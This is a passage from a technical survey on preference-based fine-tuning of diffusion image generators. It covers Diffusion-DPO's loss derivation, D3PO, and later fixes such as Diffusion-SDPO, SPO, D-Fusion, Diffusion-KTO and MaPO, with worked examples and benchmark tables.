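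$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\hat{r}_\theta(c, x^w) - \hat{r}_\theta(c, x^l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat{r}_\theta(c, x) = \beta \log p_\theta(x \mid c) - \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the generator's log-ratios in place of the scores. The derivation is exact up to this point. One round of supervised training replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

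### From images to trajectories

DPO needs each answer's log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model. This is easy to compute for a language model's answer but can't be computed for a diffusion model's finished image. Diffusion-DPO therefore works with whole denoising trajectories, whose log-probabilities are sums of simple Gaussian terms. It gives each trajectory a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ and defines an image's reward as the average over all trajectories that could have produced it.

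It also moves the KL penalty from images to trajectories, which gives the same upper bound that DPOK uses. In the ideal case, this doesn't change the optimal image distribution. If the reward depends only on the finished image, the best trajectory distribution is $p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\exp(r(c, x_0)/\beta)/Z(c)$, and summing over the trajectories that end in $x_0$ gives the closed-form optimum for images. A real model has a fixed starting noise distribution and Gaussian steps, so it can only approximate that trajectory distribution.

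Let $D(x_{0:T}) = \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)$ be the log-ratio of a trajectory. Repeating the DPO algebra gives the loss that Liu and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$L_1(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}^w,\, x_{1:T}^l}\big[D(x_{0:T}^w) - D(x_{0:T}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The inner average runs over the trajectories by which the trained model could have reached the winner and the loser.

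### One random step instead of all of them

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Write the log-ratio of one step as

$$d_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

A sum over $T$ steps equals $T$ times the expected value of one term chosen uniformly at random. But that expectation is inside the log-sigmoid, so computing the loss would still require evaluating both models on both images at all $T$ steps.

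Jensen's inequality gets round this. The function $-\log \text{sigmoid}$ is convex, which means that the average of the losses at different steps is never smaller than the loss at the average. Moving the average over $t$ and $x_t$ outside therefore gives an upper bound:

$$L_1(\theta) \le -\mathbb{E}_{t,\, x_t^w,\, x_t^l}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta T\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1}}\big[d_t^w - d_t^l\big]\Big)\right]$$

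Each update can now use one random step per pair. The bound is loose when the steps disagree. Suppose there are two steps, and the expression inside the sigmoid equals 3 at one and −1 at the other. The loss at their average, 1, is 0.31. The separate losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 of an untrained model.

### Adding noise instead of removing it

The bound still requires noisy latents from the trajectories the trained model would have followed to produce a given image. These latents cannot be sampled directly, because the sampler starts from noise and the resulting image can't be chosen in advance. Wallace and colleagues instead added noise to the finished image with the usual mixing formula, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$.

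This is an approximation, and the new loss may be higher or lower than the one it replaces. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) presents the derivation with the approximation before Jensen's inequality instead of after it. In either order, the result is an upper bound on an approximation, so it may not be an upper bound on $L_1$.

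*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) cites a classical result on running diffusion processes backwards that partly justifies the swap. Under this result, neighbouring latents have the same joint distribution whether noise is being added or removed. It applies here only if the network perfectly denoises images like the ones it generates and the dataset consists of such images. But Diffusion-DPO's training images come from other models, and its training deliberately makes the network worse at denoising some of them. The approximation is therefore probably best at the start, when the network has just come from ordinary denoising training.

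With forward noising, the remaining average over $x_{t-1}$ has an exact answer. Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the latent $x_{t-1}$ follows a Gaussian with a known mean. Averaging $d_t$ over it leaves a difference between two KL divergences, one from this Gaussian to the trained model's step and one from it to the reference model's step. When all the Gaussians have the same width, each divergence is proportional to a squared error in the predicted noise:

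$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1}}[d_t] = -w(t)\Big(\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\Big)$$

The weight $w(t)$ collects the constants of the noise schedule. Replacing it with a single constant would simplify the loss further, much as Ho and colleagues simplified the ordinary diffusion loss.

### The loss, with numbers

Let $\Delta^w$ be the change in the winner's squared error, meaning the trained model's error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy latent, and let $\Delta^l$ be the same for the loser. The final loss, in the form that Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give it, is

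$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta T w(t)\,\big[\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big]\Big)\right]$$

The loss falls when the trained model becomes better at denoising the winner, relative to the reference model, than at denoising the loser.

Take $\beta T w(t) = 2000$ and errors averaged over all the numbers in the latent.

| Image | Reference model's error | Trained model's error | Change |
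|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1000 | 0.0996 | −0.0004 |
| Loser | 0.1200 | 0.1201 | +0.0001 |

- The difference between the changes is $-0.0004 - 0.0001 = -0.0005$.
- Multiplying by −2000 gives 1, and $\text{sigmoid}(1) = 0.73$. The model's implicit reward now gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%.
- The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. At the start of training, both changes were zero, the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

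Tiny changes in the errors therefore have a large effect on the loss. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off after even smaller changes, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

The gradient shows how the method differs from reward weighting and filtering:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta T w(t)\;\text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta T w(t)\big[\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big]\Big)\;\nabla_\theta\Big(\lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c)\rVert^2\Big)\right]$$

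The last factor is the gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss on the winner minus the same gradient on the loser. Reward weighting can only make the model imitate a bad image less strongly, while Diffusion-DPO moves the model away from it. The sigmoid factor scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 in the example, and it would be 0.73 if the model ranked the pair incorrectly by the same margin. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

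The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can also fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that the error on the preferred image can keep rising during training.

### One training update

1. Draw a prompt and its preference pair from the dataset, and encode both images as latents.
2. Choose a random step $t$ and add noise to both latents at that level. Lei and colleagues draw separate noise for each image, but using the same noise for both makes the comparison less variable.
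3. Run the trained model and the frozen reference model on both noisy latents, storing activations only for the trained model.
4. Compare all four predictions with the noise that was added, compute the loss, and update the trained model.

Training on one pair takes four forward calls of the denoising network, two of which need a backward pass. It requires no sampling, decoding or reward model. DDPO makes 50 calls just to generate one image, and ReFL makes about 35 for each gradient. The main extra computation compared with ordinary training is running the reference model.

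### Data and settings

Diffusion-DPO trains on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, the collection of online choices used to train PickScore. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) prepares the data the same way, dropping the roughly 12% of pairs that were ties, which leaves 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt. SDXL-beta and the Dreamlike models generated the images. Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor.

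The same re-run used large batches of 2,048 pairs per update, accumulating gradients over 256 rounds on eight A100 GPUs. At that size, one pass over the data takes about 416 updates. *InPO* (2025) reports 2,000 updates for the Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, which would be nearly five passes.

Later papers disagree about the original settings. The 2024 re-run used $\beta = 2000$, which it cites as the Diffusion-DPO value. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) also followed Wallace and colleagues, but used 3,000 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL. The values are probably this large because the errors are averaged over the latent instead of summed. A latent has 16,384 numbers, so multiplying the average by 2,000 is the same as multiplying the sum by about 0.12. Jiang and colleagues also give the original learning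 rate as $2.048 \times 10^{-5}$ after scaling for batch size, about 21 times the rate they used. A later paper's re-run of Diffusion-DPO may therefore differ considerably from the original model.

### What the training achieved

The released models avoid that problem. Jiang and colleagues used six automatic scorers to compare images from the Diffusion-DPO checkpoints its inventors had published with images from the base models. The table gives the share of prompts on which the Diffusion-DPO image scored higher. PartiPrompts is a public set of test prompts, and HPSv3 is a later version of the Human Preference Score.

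| Scorer | SD v1.5, 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts | SD v1.5, 1,632 PartiPrompts | SDXL, 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts | SDXL, 1,632 PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4% | 67.3% | 71.7% | 64.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.7% | 64.8% | 77.6% | 70.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.3% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageReward | 60.6% | 61.0% | 65.8% | 69.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 55.9% | 53.6% | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| LAION aesthetic | 65.1% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 57.5% |

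Every figure is above 50%. With 424 prompts, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so only SDXL's 53.3% on the aesthetic score could easily be due to chance. The PickScore results are the least surprising, because PickScore was trained on the same kind of online choices as the generators. The ImageReward results are better evidence, because ImageReward's training labels came from hired annotators and a different set of images. Training did not use any scorer, so these gains are less likely than DRaFT's gains on HPSv2 to come from exploiting one scorer's quirks.

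Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL even though, as *InPO* points out, the images in Pick-a-Pic are worse than SDXL's own. A method that imitates the preferred images would train SDXL on these worse images. Diffusion-DPO instead learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected images, which can show how to improve even when both are mediocre.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes applying Diffusion-DPO to base models with two billion and eight billion parameters. The team trained rank-128 LoRA matrices on all the linear layers, for 4,000 updates on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. In each comparison, about three people voted on the images for each of 128 captions from PartiPrompts. The team concluded that the method tuned both models effectively for human preference, and found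 that the images were generally more attractive and had better-spelled text. The spelling result is encouraging because spelling depends on following the prompt as well as on style. However, each comparison had fewer than 400 votes, and the developers were testing their own product. Liu and colleagues add that the training of SD3-Turbo, a faster version, also relied on DPO-tuned models.

### D3PO: the same idea on the model's own trajectories

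Yang and colleagues started from the reinforcement-learning view of denoising, in which each step is an action. They considered applying DPO to a whole trajectory at once, but storing the activations takes about 6 GB per latent even with LoRA, and a trajectory has 20 to 50 latents. The total exceeds 100 GB. D3PO therefore applies the loss to one step at a time:

$$L_t(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t^l, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t^l, c)}\right)\right]$$

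This resembles the Diffusion-DPO loss before forward noising, but here $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are latents the model produced while sampling. For each prompt, D3PO starts two 20-step runs from the same noise and adds fresh noise at every step, so the runs end in different pictures. A person picks the better picture, and training treats all 20 of the winner's steps as better than the loser's.

D3PO is closely related to DDPO. When the trained model still equals the reference model, the gradient of $L_t$ is the policy gradient for a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Both methods give every step the same credit.

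Yang and colleagues argue that D3PO is equivalent to learning the best reward model and then training on it. Their argument is incomplete because it applies the closed-form optimum to single steps but leaves out the normalising constant. This is harmless at the first step, where both runs start from the same latent and the constant would cancel. At later steps the two latents differ, so their constants may also differ and fail to cancel.

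The D3PO paper also replaces each trajectory's actual reward with its expected value, and bounds how far this can shift the preference probabilities. The proof divides a variance by the size of the shift, $t$, but Chebyshev's inequality requires dividing by $t^2$. If the expected rewards span a range of 2 and the actual rewards vary around them with a variance of 0.1, the corrected bound guarantees only that the probability shifts by less than 0.70, with 90% confidence. This is too loose to justify the method, so the case for D3PO depends on its experiments.

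### D3PO's experiments

Yang and colleagues first tested whether comparisons could replace scores. They trained Stable Diffusion with the names of 45 common animals as prompts, using three of DDPO's objectives: small JPEG files, large JPEG files and a high LAION aesthetic score. For D3PO, a program compared the scores of each pair of images and reported only which was higher, while DDPO, DPOK and reward weighting used the scores themselves. Over 400 epochs of 80 images each, D3PO did nearly as well as the other methods.

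So the size of the reward difference mattered little on these tasks. But the test gives little evidence of how well D3PO learns from inconsistent human preferences, because a computed score is always consistent and people often disagree about which image is better.

The experiments with human labels took on faults for which no good automatic judge existed.

- **Hands.** People sorted 1,000 images of "1 hand" in each of five epochs. The share of normal hands rose, and more of them had five fingers. Some deformities remained, and most of the hands now appeared in the same open-fingered position, which suggests that the model improved partly by drawing an easier pose.
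- **Anime characters.** With the anime model Anything v5 and 442 prompts, the rate of deformed figures fell sharply at first and then levelled off.
- **Safety.** The prompts were suggestive phrases such as "ambiguous beauty". Over ten epochs of 1,000 images, one person labelled the images and another checked the labels. By the end, the model consistently produced safe images for these prompts.

The main test measured how well images matched their prompts. Yang and colleagues used 4,000 of ImageReward's 10,000 prompts in each of ten epochs, generating two images per prompt, and 16 people gave feedback. Five other people then compared the results on 300 prompts. One baseline was fine-tuned on the preferred images alone, and another used reward weighting.

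| Method | Chosen as best match to the prompt | ImageReward score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 0.04 | 30.7 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 11.0% | 0.08 | 31.0 |
| Reward weighting | 18.7% | 0.17 | 31.5 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 | 31.9 |

The four shares add up to 100%, so the judges were choosing among four images, where chance is 25%. That makes 55.7% a much stronger result than ReFL's 58.4% in a choice between two, where chance is 50%. D3PO's ImageReward score rose by 0.23, about half of what ReFL and DPOK gained on other prompts, but those methods trained on ImageReward itself. The judges chose images from the model trained only on preferred images no more often than images from the unchanged model, which suggests that the losing images contain useful information.

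### What the labels and trajectories cost

D3PO's storage needs are modest. Generating an image in 20 steps produces 21 latents, which together take about 0.7 MB in half precision, so the 8,000 images of one epoch in the main test need about 5.5 GB. The computation is more demanding. Generating each pair takes 40 denoising steps, and training on it takes 80 network calls, half of them with a backward pass. Guidance adds more computation. The training runs used four V100 GPUs with 32 GB each.

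Labeling is the largest burden. Ten epochs with 4,000 prompts each require at least 40,000 comparisons, and training has to wait after each epoch while people make them. Xu and colleagues collected about 137,000 compared pairs for ImageReward, but only once, and ReFL, DPOK and many other experiments have since used the resulting reward model. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the same tradeoff. Training without a reward model avoids the risk of specifying one badly, but leaves nothing to reuse in later rounds or apply to new prompts.

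To label simple faults with less work, Yang and colleagues generated seven images from the same starting noise and had people mark only the deformed or unsafe ones. Every unmarked image counts as better than every marked one, so if three of the seven are marked, seven quick judgements can yield 12 preference pairs.

In these experiments, the model from each epoch also became the reference model for the next. The loss therefore limits how far the model moves within an epoch, but not how far the final model can end up from the original one.

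### Forward noising or real trajectories

Forward noising lets Diffusion-DPO use any labelled pair of images, including pictures from other generators. Lei and colleagues trained with the same kind of loss on 44,100 pairs for 1,000 simulated users, in which an image that wins for one user can lose for another. A method that trains on stored trajectories can't use images without them. Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025) explain this limitation in *D-Fusion*. The most instructive pair would be two nearly identical pictures, only one of which follows the prompt. An image editor could easily make such a pair, but an edited picture has no denoising trajectory, so Hu and colleagues built the pairs inside the sampler by blending the attention layers of two runs at every step.

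Real trajectories avoid the approximation and show the model's current mistakes. If training corrects one fault but introduces another, D3PO can respond to the new one, while a fixed dataset contains only the faults of the models that generated it.

It is less clear how much harm the approximation does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, blame it for large estimation errors and slow training. They run the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards, from the finished image to noise, to recover a trajectory that could have produced it. This works if the network's predictions at neighbouring steps are almost equal. They report that training converges more than twice as fast as with Diffusion-DPO, but their loss also has two error terms instead of four, so the speed-up doesn't measure the harm from forward noising alone. The recovered trajectories are also inexact, because they come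 from the reference model, not the model in training. Recovering each one takes a network call at every step, while forward noising takes none.

Real trajectories also give a noisier training signal. *Advantage Weighted Matching* points out that DDPO trains the network to match the next noisy latent, whereas ordinary diffusion training uses the clean image as its target. D3PO uses the same noisy target as DDPO, and every $x_{t-1}$ it trains on contains fresh random noise, most of which is unrelated to why a person preferred the image. Diffusion-DPO computes the exact average over this noise when it converts log-ratios into prediction errors.

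## 2024 to 2026: faults found in Diffusion-DPO and the proposed repairs

Many later methods built on Diffusion-DPO, but from 2024 researchers reported that it could make a model worse at denoising the images people preferred. They also found weaknesses in how it uses labels, in the stored pairs it depends on and in its need for a reference model. Several repairs bring back something Diffusion-DPO had removed, such as a scorer, and some have only automatic scores as evidence of improvement.

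### The winner can get worse

In the earlier worked example of the Diffusion-DPO loss, the winner's denoising error fell by 0.0004 and the loser's rose by 0.0001, which gave a loss of 0.31 with $\beta T w(t) = 2000$. If the winner's error instead rises by 0.0010 and the loser's by 0.0015, the difference between the two changes is still −0.0005 and the loss is still 0.31, although the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image.

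*Diffusion-SDPO* measured this on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Over 2,000 updates, both errors tended to rise while the gap between them widened as intended. In longer runs, the images developed saturated colours and texture artefacts. Their average HPSv2 and PickScore values rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

Language models trained with DPO have the same fault, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. In its simplest experiments, three language models were each trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, such as "Yes" or "No". The probability of the preferred answer fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96.

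*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO raises the loser's error deliberately, to steer denoising away from rejected images. This does harm when the same weight update also raises the winner's error. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) gives a reason why the loser comes to dominate. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the winner's gradient shrinks as its error falls, while the loser's gradient grows as training pushes its error up. The paper proposes capping the loser's gradient at the size of the winner's prediction error.

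Diffusion-SDPO calculates how much of the loser's gradient is safe to use. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights, and let $\lambda$ scale the loser's. One update with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the winner's error by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\lVert G_w \rVert^2 - \lambda\, G_w \cdot G_l\right)$$

If $G_w \cdot G_l$ is zero or negative, the winner's error does not rise for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, it does not rise as long as $\lambda \le \lVert G_w \rVert^2 / (G_w \cdot G_l)$. For example, with $G_w = (1, 0)$ and $G_l = (2, 1)$, the limit is 0.5, and an unscaled update would raise the winner's error by $\eta$.

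Computing this limit exactly increased training time by about 72%. The practical version replaces $G_w$ and $G_l$ with $g^w$ and $g^l$, the errors in the predicted noise, which training has already computed:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1 - \mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^w \rVert^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

The result is clipped between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is a safety margin for the approximation. This version took 184 seconds per update, compared with 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO. The proof does not cover the approximate version, and even the exact limit protects the winner only when updates are small.

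The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5, original | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| SD v1.5, fine-tuned on winners only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.66 |
| SD v1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| SD v1.5, Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, original | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.90 |
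| SDXL, fine-tuned on winners only | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 1.02 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 6.13 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, these four scorers scored the repaired model's image higher than plain Diffusion-DPO's in 66% to 79% of comparisons. But fine-tuning on the winners alone did about as well. The choice of $\mu = 0.9$ for this model may explain why. If the two prediction errors are equally large and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.2, so training discards most of the loser's gradient.

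SDXL's own images are better than Pick-a-Pic's, and training it to imitate the dataset's preferred images lowered all four scores. On SDXL, the safeguard scored only slightly higher than plain Diffusion-DPO. All this evidence comes from automatic scorers.

### One label for every noise level

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO use a finished image's preference label for every denoising step. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers developed step-aware methods because this approach assumes that the preference stays fixed across steps.

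The label also combines several judgements. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The winner arranges the animals better, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Applying the label to every denoising step teaches the model to prefer the bad leg too. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes the same conflict for any quality on which the overall winner is worse than the loser.

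Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) creates a new pair at each step:

1. From the current latent $x_t$, draw four candidates for $x_{t-1}$.
2. Score them with a preference model that also takes the step number as input, and make the best and the worst into a pair.
3. Continue sampling from one of the four, chosen at random.

The loss is D3PO's, except that the winner and the loser now come from the same latent:

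$$L_t(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t, c)}\right)\right]$$

This small change removes a gap in D3PO's derivation, because the normalising constant depends only on the prompt, the step and $x_t$, and so cancels. It also simplifies the expression inside the sigmoid. Both candidates come from a Gaussian with the same mean, so the expression equals

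$$\frac{\beta}{s_t^2}\,(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})\cdot(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l)$$

Training therefore moves the predicted mean in the direction from the loser to the winner. The model makes only one prediction for the pair, so it can't lower the loss by getting worse at denoising a separate losing image.

SPO needs a reward model again. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned PickScore on noisy versions of the Pick-a-Pic images, adding the same noise to both images in a pair and assuming that the preference stayed the same. SPO was meant to remove this assumption, but its reward model still relies on it. The fine-tuning was essential, since using the ordinary PickScore made the generator worse than the original model on three of the four scorers.

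The table compares SPO with the released Diffusion-DPO model on SDXL. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 53.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.94 | 6.02 | 59.6 |
| SPO | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.08 | 6.36 | 55.2 |

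Ten people also compared the two models' images for 300 prompts. SPO won 58.3% of the comparisons for visual appeal and 52.8% for general preference. If each prompt counts as one comparison, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so only the visual appeal result is clearly above chance.

SPO's images match their prompts less well than Diffusion-DPO's. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on Pick-a-Pic prompts, SPO's image had a higher CLIP similarity to the prompt than the original SDXL's only 33% of the time, compared with 62% for Diffusion-DPO. After one step, candidates share almost the same layout, so SPO mainly learns about fine detail. For SDXL, Liang and colleagues had to run the candidates for four steps before comparing them, because after one step they were too similar to judge.

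SPO took about 234 GPU-hours on SDXL, including training its scorer, while Diffusion-DPO took 4,800. But SPO needs random sampling steps, so it doesn't work with flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, which sample deterministically.

Later methods address both the scorer and this restriction. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the diffusion model itself to score noisy latents, which avoids decoding each candidate into an image. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* gives feedback at each step without a step-aware scorer and works on flow-matching models too.

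### Old images and mismatched pairs

A fixed dataset such as Pick-a-Pic can't show the current model's faults, and improving the dataset helps only to some extent. Jiang and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on HPDv3, a newer dataset with 1.17 million annotated pairs. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 with the full dataset, but only to 0.82 with a subset of high-quality images.

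Another approach is to generate new pairs during training. As a baseline, *PrefPI* (2026) uses an iterative version of Diffusion-DPO in which the current model generates a new batch each round and a ranking rule chooses the winners and losers. With new pairs, the model still lowered the loss by denoising the losers badly. Training became much more stable after the researchers limited this effect, clipped the gradients and averaged the weights over time.

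New pairs can still be hard to learn from if the two images differ in many ways. If one picture shows a monkey eating a sandwich in a park and the other shows a monkey without a sandwich in a kitchen, the label does not indicate that the sandwich mattered. D-Fusion, the method by Hu and colleagues, creates a winner that resembles the loser:

1. Generate several images for a prompt, and choose one that matches it well and one that matches it badly.
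2. Use the network's cross-attention to find where the objects named in the prompt appear in the good image.
3. Start again from the bad image's noise. At every step, replace the self-attention keys and values in that area with those from the good image.
4. Train with DPO on the new image as the winner and the bad image as the loser.

The keys and values carry information about what each part of the image should contain, so the new image takes its objects from the good image and its background from the bad one.

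Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 40 prompts for each of three templates. They chose the pairs using CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The table gives average CLIPScores for prompts the model had not trained on.

| Prompt template | Original | Plain DPO | DPO with D-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal doing something | 0.3725 | 0.3733 | 0.3758 |
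| An object's colour and material | 0.3396 | 0.3407 | 0.3446 |
| The positions of two objects | 0.3213 | 0.3230 | 0.3276 |

D-Fusion's CLIPScore gains are about four times those of plain DPO, but they are small, and CLIPScore also supplied the training labels. In the human test, which is better evidence, 22 people compared images from the three models and chose D-Fusion's most often for all three templates.

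Hu and colleagues also tried recovering trajectories by running the DDIM sampler backwards from the finished images. This gave no noticeable improvement, although Inversion-DPO had used the same technique successfully.

Similar pairs can also make the loss less stable. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026), which trains a video generator, analyses nearly identical pairs. In these pairs, the winner's and loser's gradients oppose each other, and if the loser's is larger, the winner becomes less likely. The paper adds a penalty whenever the trained model does worse than the reference model on the winner. D-Fusion's pairs may need similar protection in longer training.

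### Likes and dislikes instead of pairs

Collecting preference pairs is expensive, while many websites already record whether a user liked a single image. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which learns from these labels. It adapts KTO, a language-model method named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

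Let $\ell$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of one denoising step under the trained and reference models, the same quantity that DPO compares between two images. Diffusion-KTO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sigmoid}\big(y\,(\ell - q)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is +1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The reference point $q$ estimates how far the model has moved on unrelated examples and is never below zero.

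Each image now contributes separately, which reduces the problem with the DPO loss. Suppose $q = 0$ and 80% of the training images are liked, the proportion Li and colleagues used.

- If the liked image's error falls by 0.0004 and the disliked image's rises by 0.0001, the objective increases from 0.50 to $0.8 \times 0.69 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.66$.
- If the errors rise by 0.0010 and 0.0015, it falls to $0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.29$.

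Diffusion-DPO gives both cases the same loss, but Diffusion-KTO penalises the second.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with Diffusion-KTO and collected 300 judgements on 100 prompts from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model 75% of the time, to a model fine-tuned on the preferred images 72% of the time, and to the released Diffusion-DPO model 69% of the time. These margins are too large to be due to chance, even with so few prompts. They are the strongest human evidence for any of these repairs, though they were measured only on an older base model.

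However, Li and colleagues derived their likes from the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic instead of collecting real ones. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. The results show that training can succeed without keeping the pairs together, but not that likes from the web, which people give for many reasons, would work as well.

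### Training without a reference model

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, removed Diffusion-DPO's reference model to save memory, and because they thought it held the trained model back when people wanted a style the original rarely produces. Their method, MaPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = e^w - \beta \log \text{sigmoid}\big(T\,(\phi(e^w) - \phi(e^l))\big), \qquad \phi(e) = \frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}$$

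Here $e^w$ and $e^l$ are the denoising errors on the winner and the loser, omitting a per-step weight. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss on the winner, which discourages the model from getting worse at denoising it. The second term widens the gap between winner and loser, since $\phi$ falls as the error rises.

Without the reference model, the second term also depends on how hard each image is to denoise. With $T = 1000$, an error of 0.10 on the winner and 0.12 on the loser gives a margin of about 9.6 and almost no loss before training begins. Swapping the errors would give a starting loss of about 9.6. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by subtracting the reference model's error on each image.

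On SDXL, MaPO reduced training time by 14.5% and peak memory from 55.9 to 46.1 GB. The memory saving matters mainly when training all the weights, because LoRA already avoids storing a second copy of the model.

To test the effect on style, Hong and colleagues made 1,000 image pairs in which the winner was a cartoon or pixel art and the loser was realistic. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred MaPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's at least 73% of the time for cartoons and almost always for pixel art. Reducing Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ from 2,500 to as little as 50 did not close the gap.

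The evidence on general preferences is less consistent. When both were trained on Pick-a-Pic, MaPO had a higher aesthetic score than Diffusion-DPO (6.17 against 6.03) but a lower PickScore (22.5 against 22.7). On Imgsys, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, MaPO ranked 7th of 25 in June 2024, the original SDXL 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, Diffusion-DPO scored higher than MaPO on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The Imgsys votes are better evidence of which images people like, and they suggest that Diffusion-DPO had not made SDXL more popular, despite its higher automatic scores.

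### Preference learning as guidance

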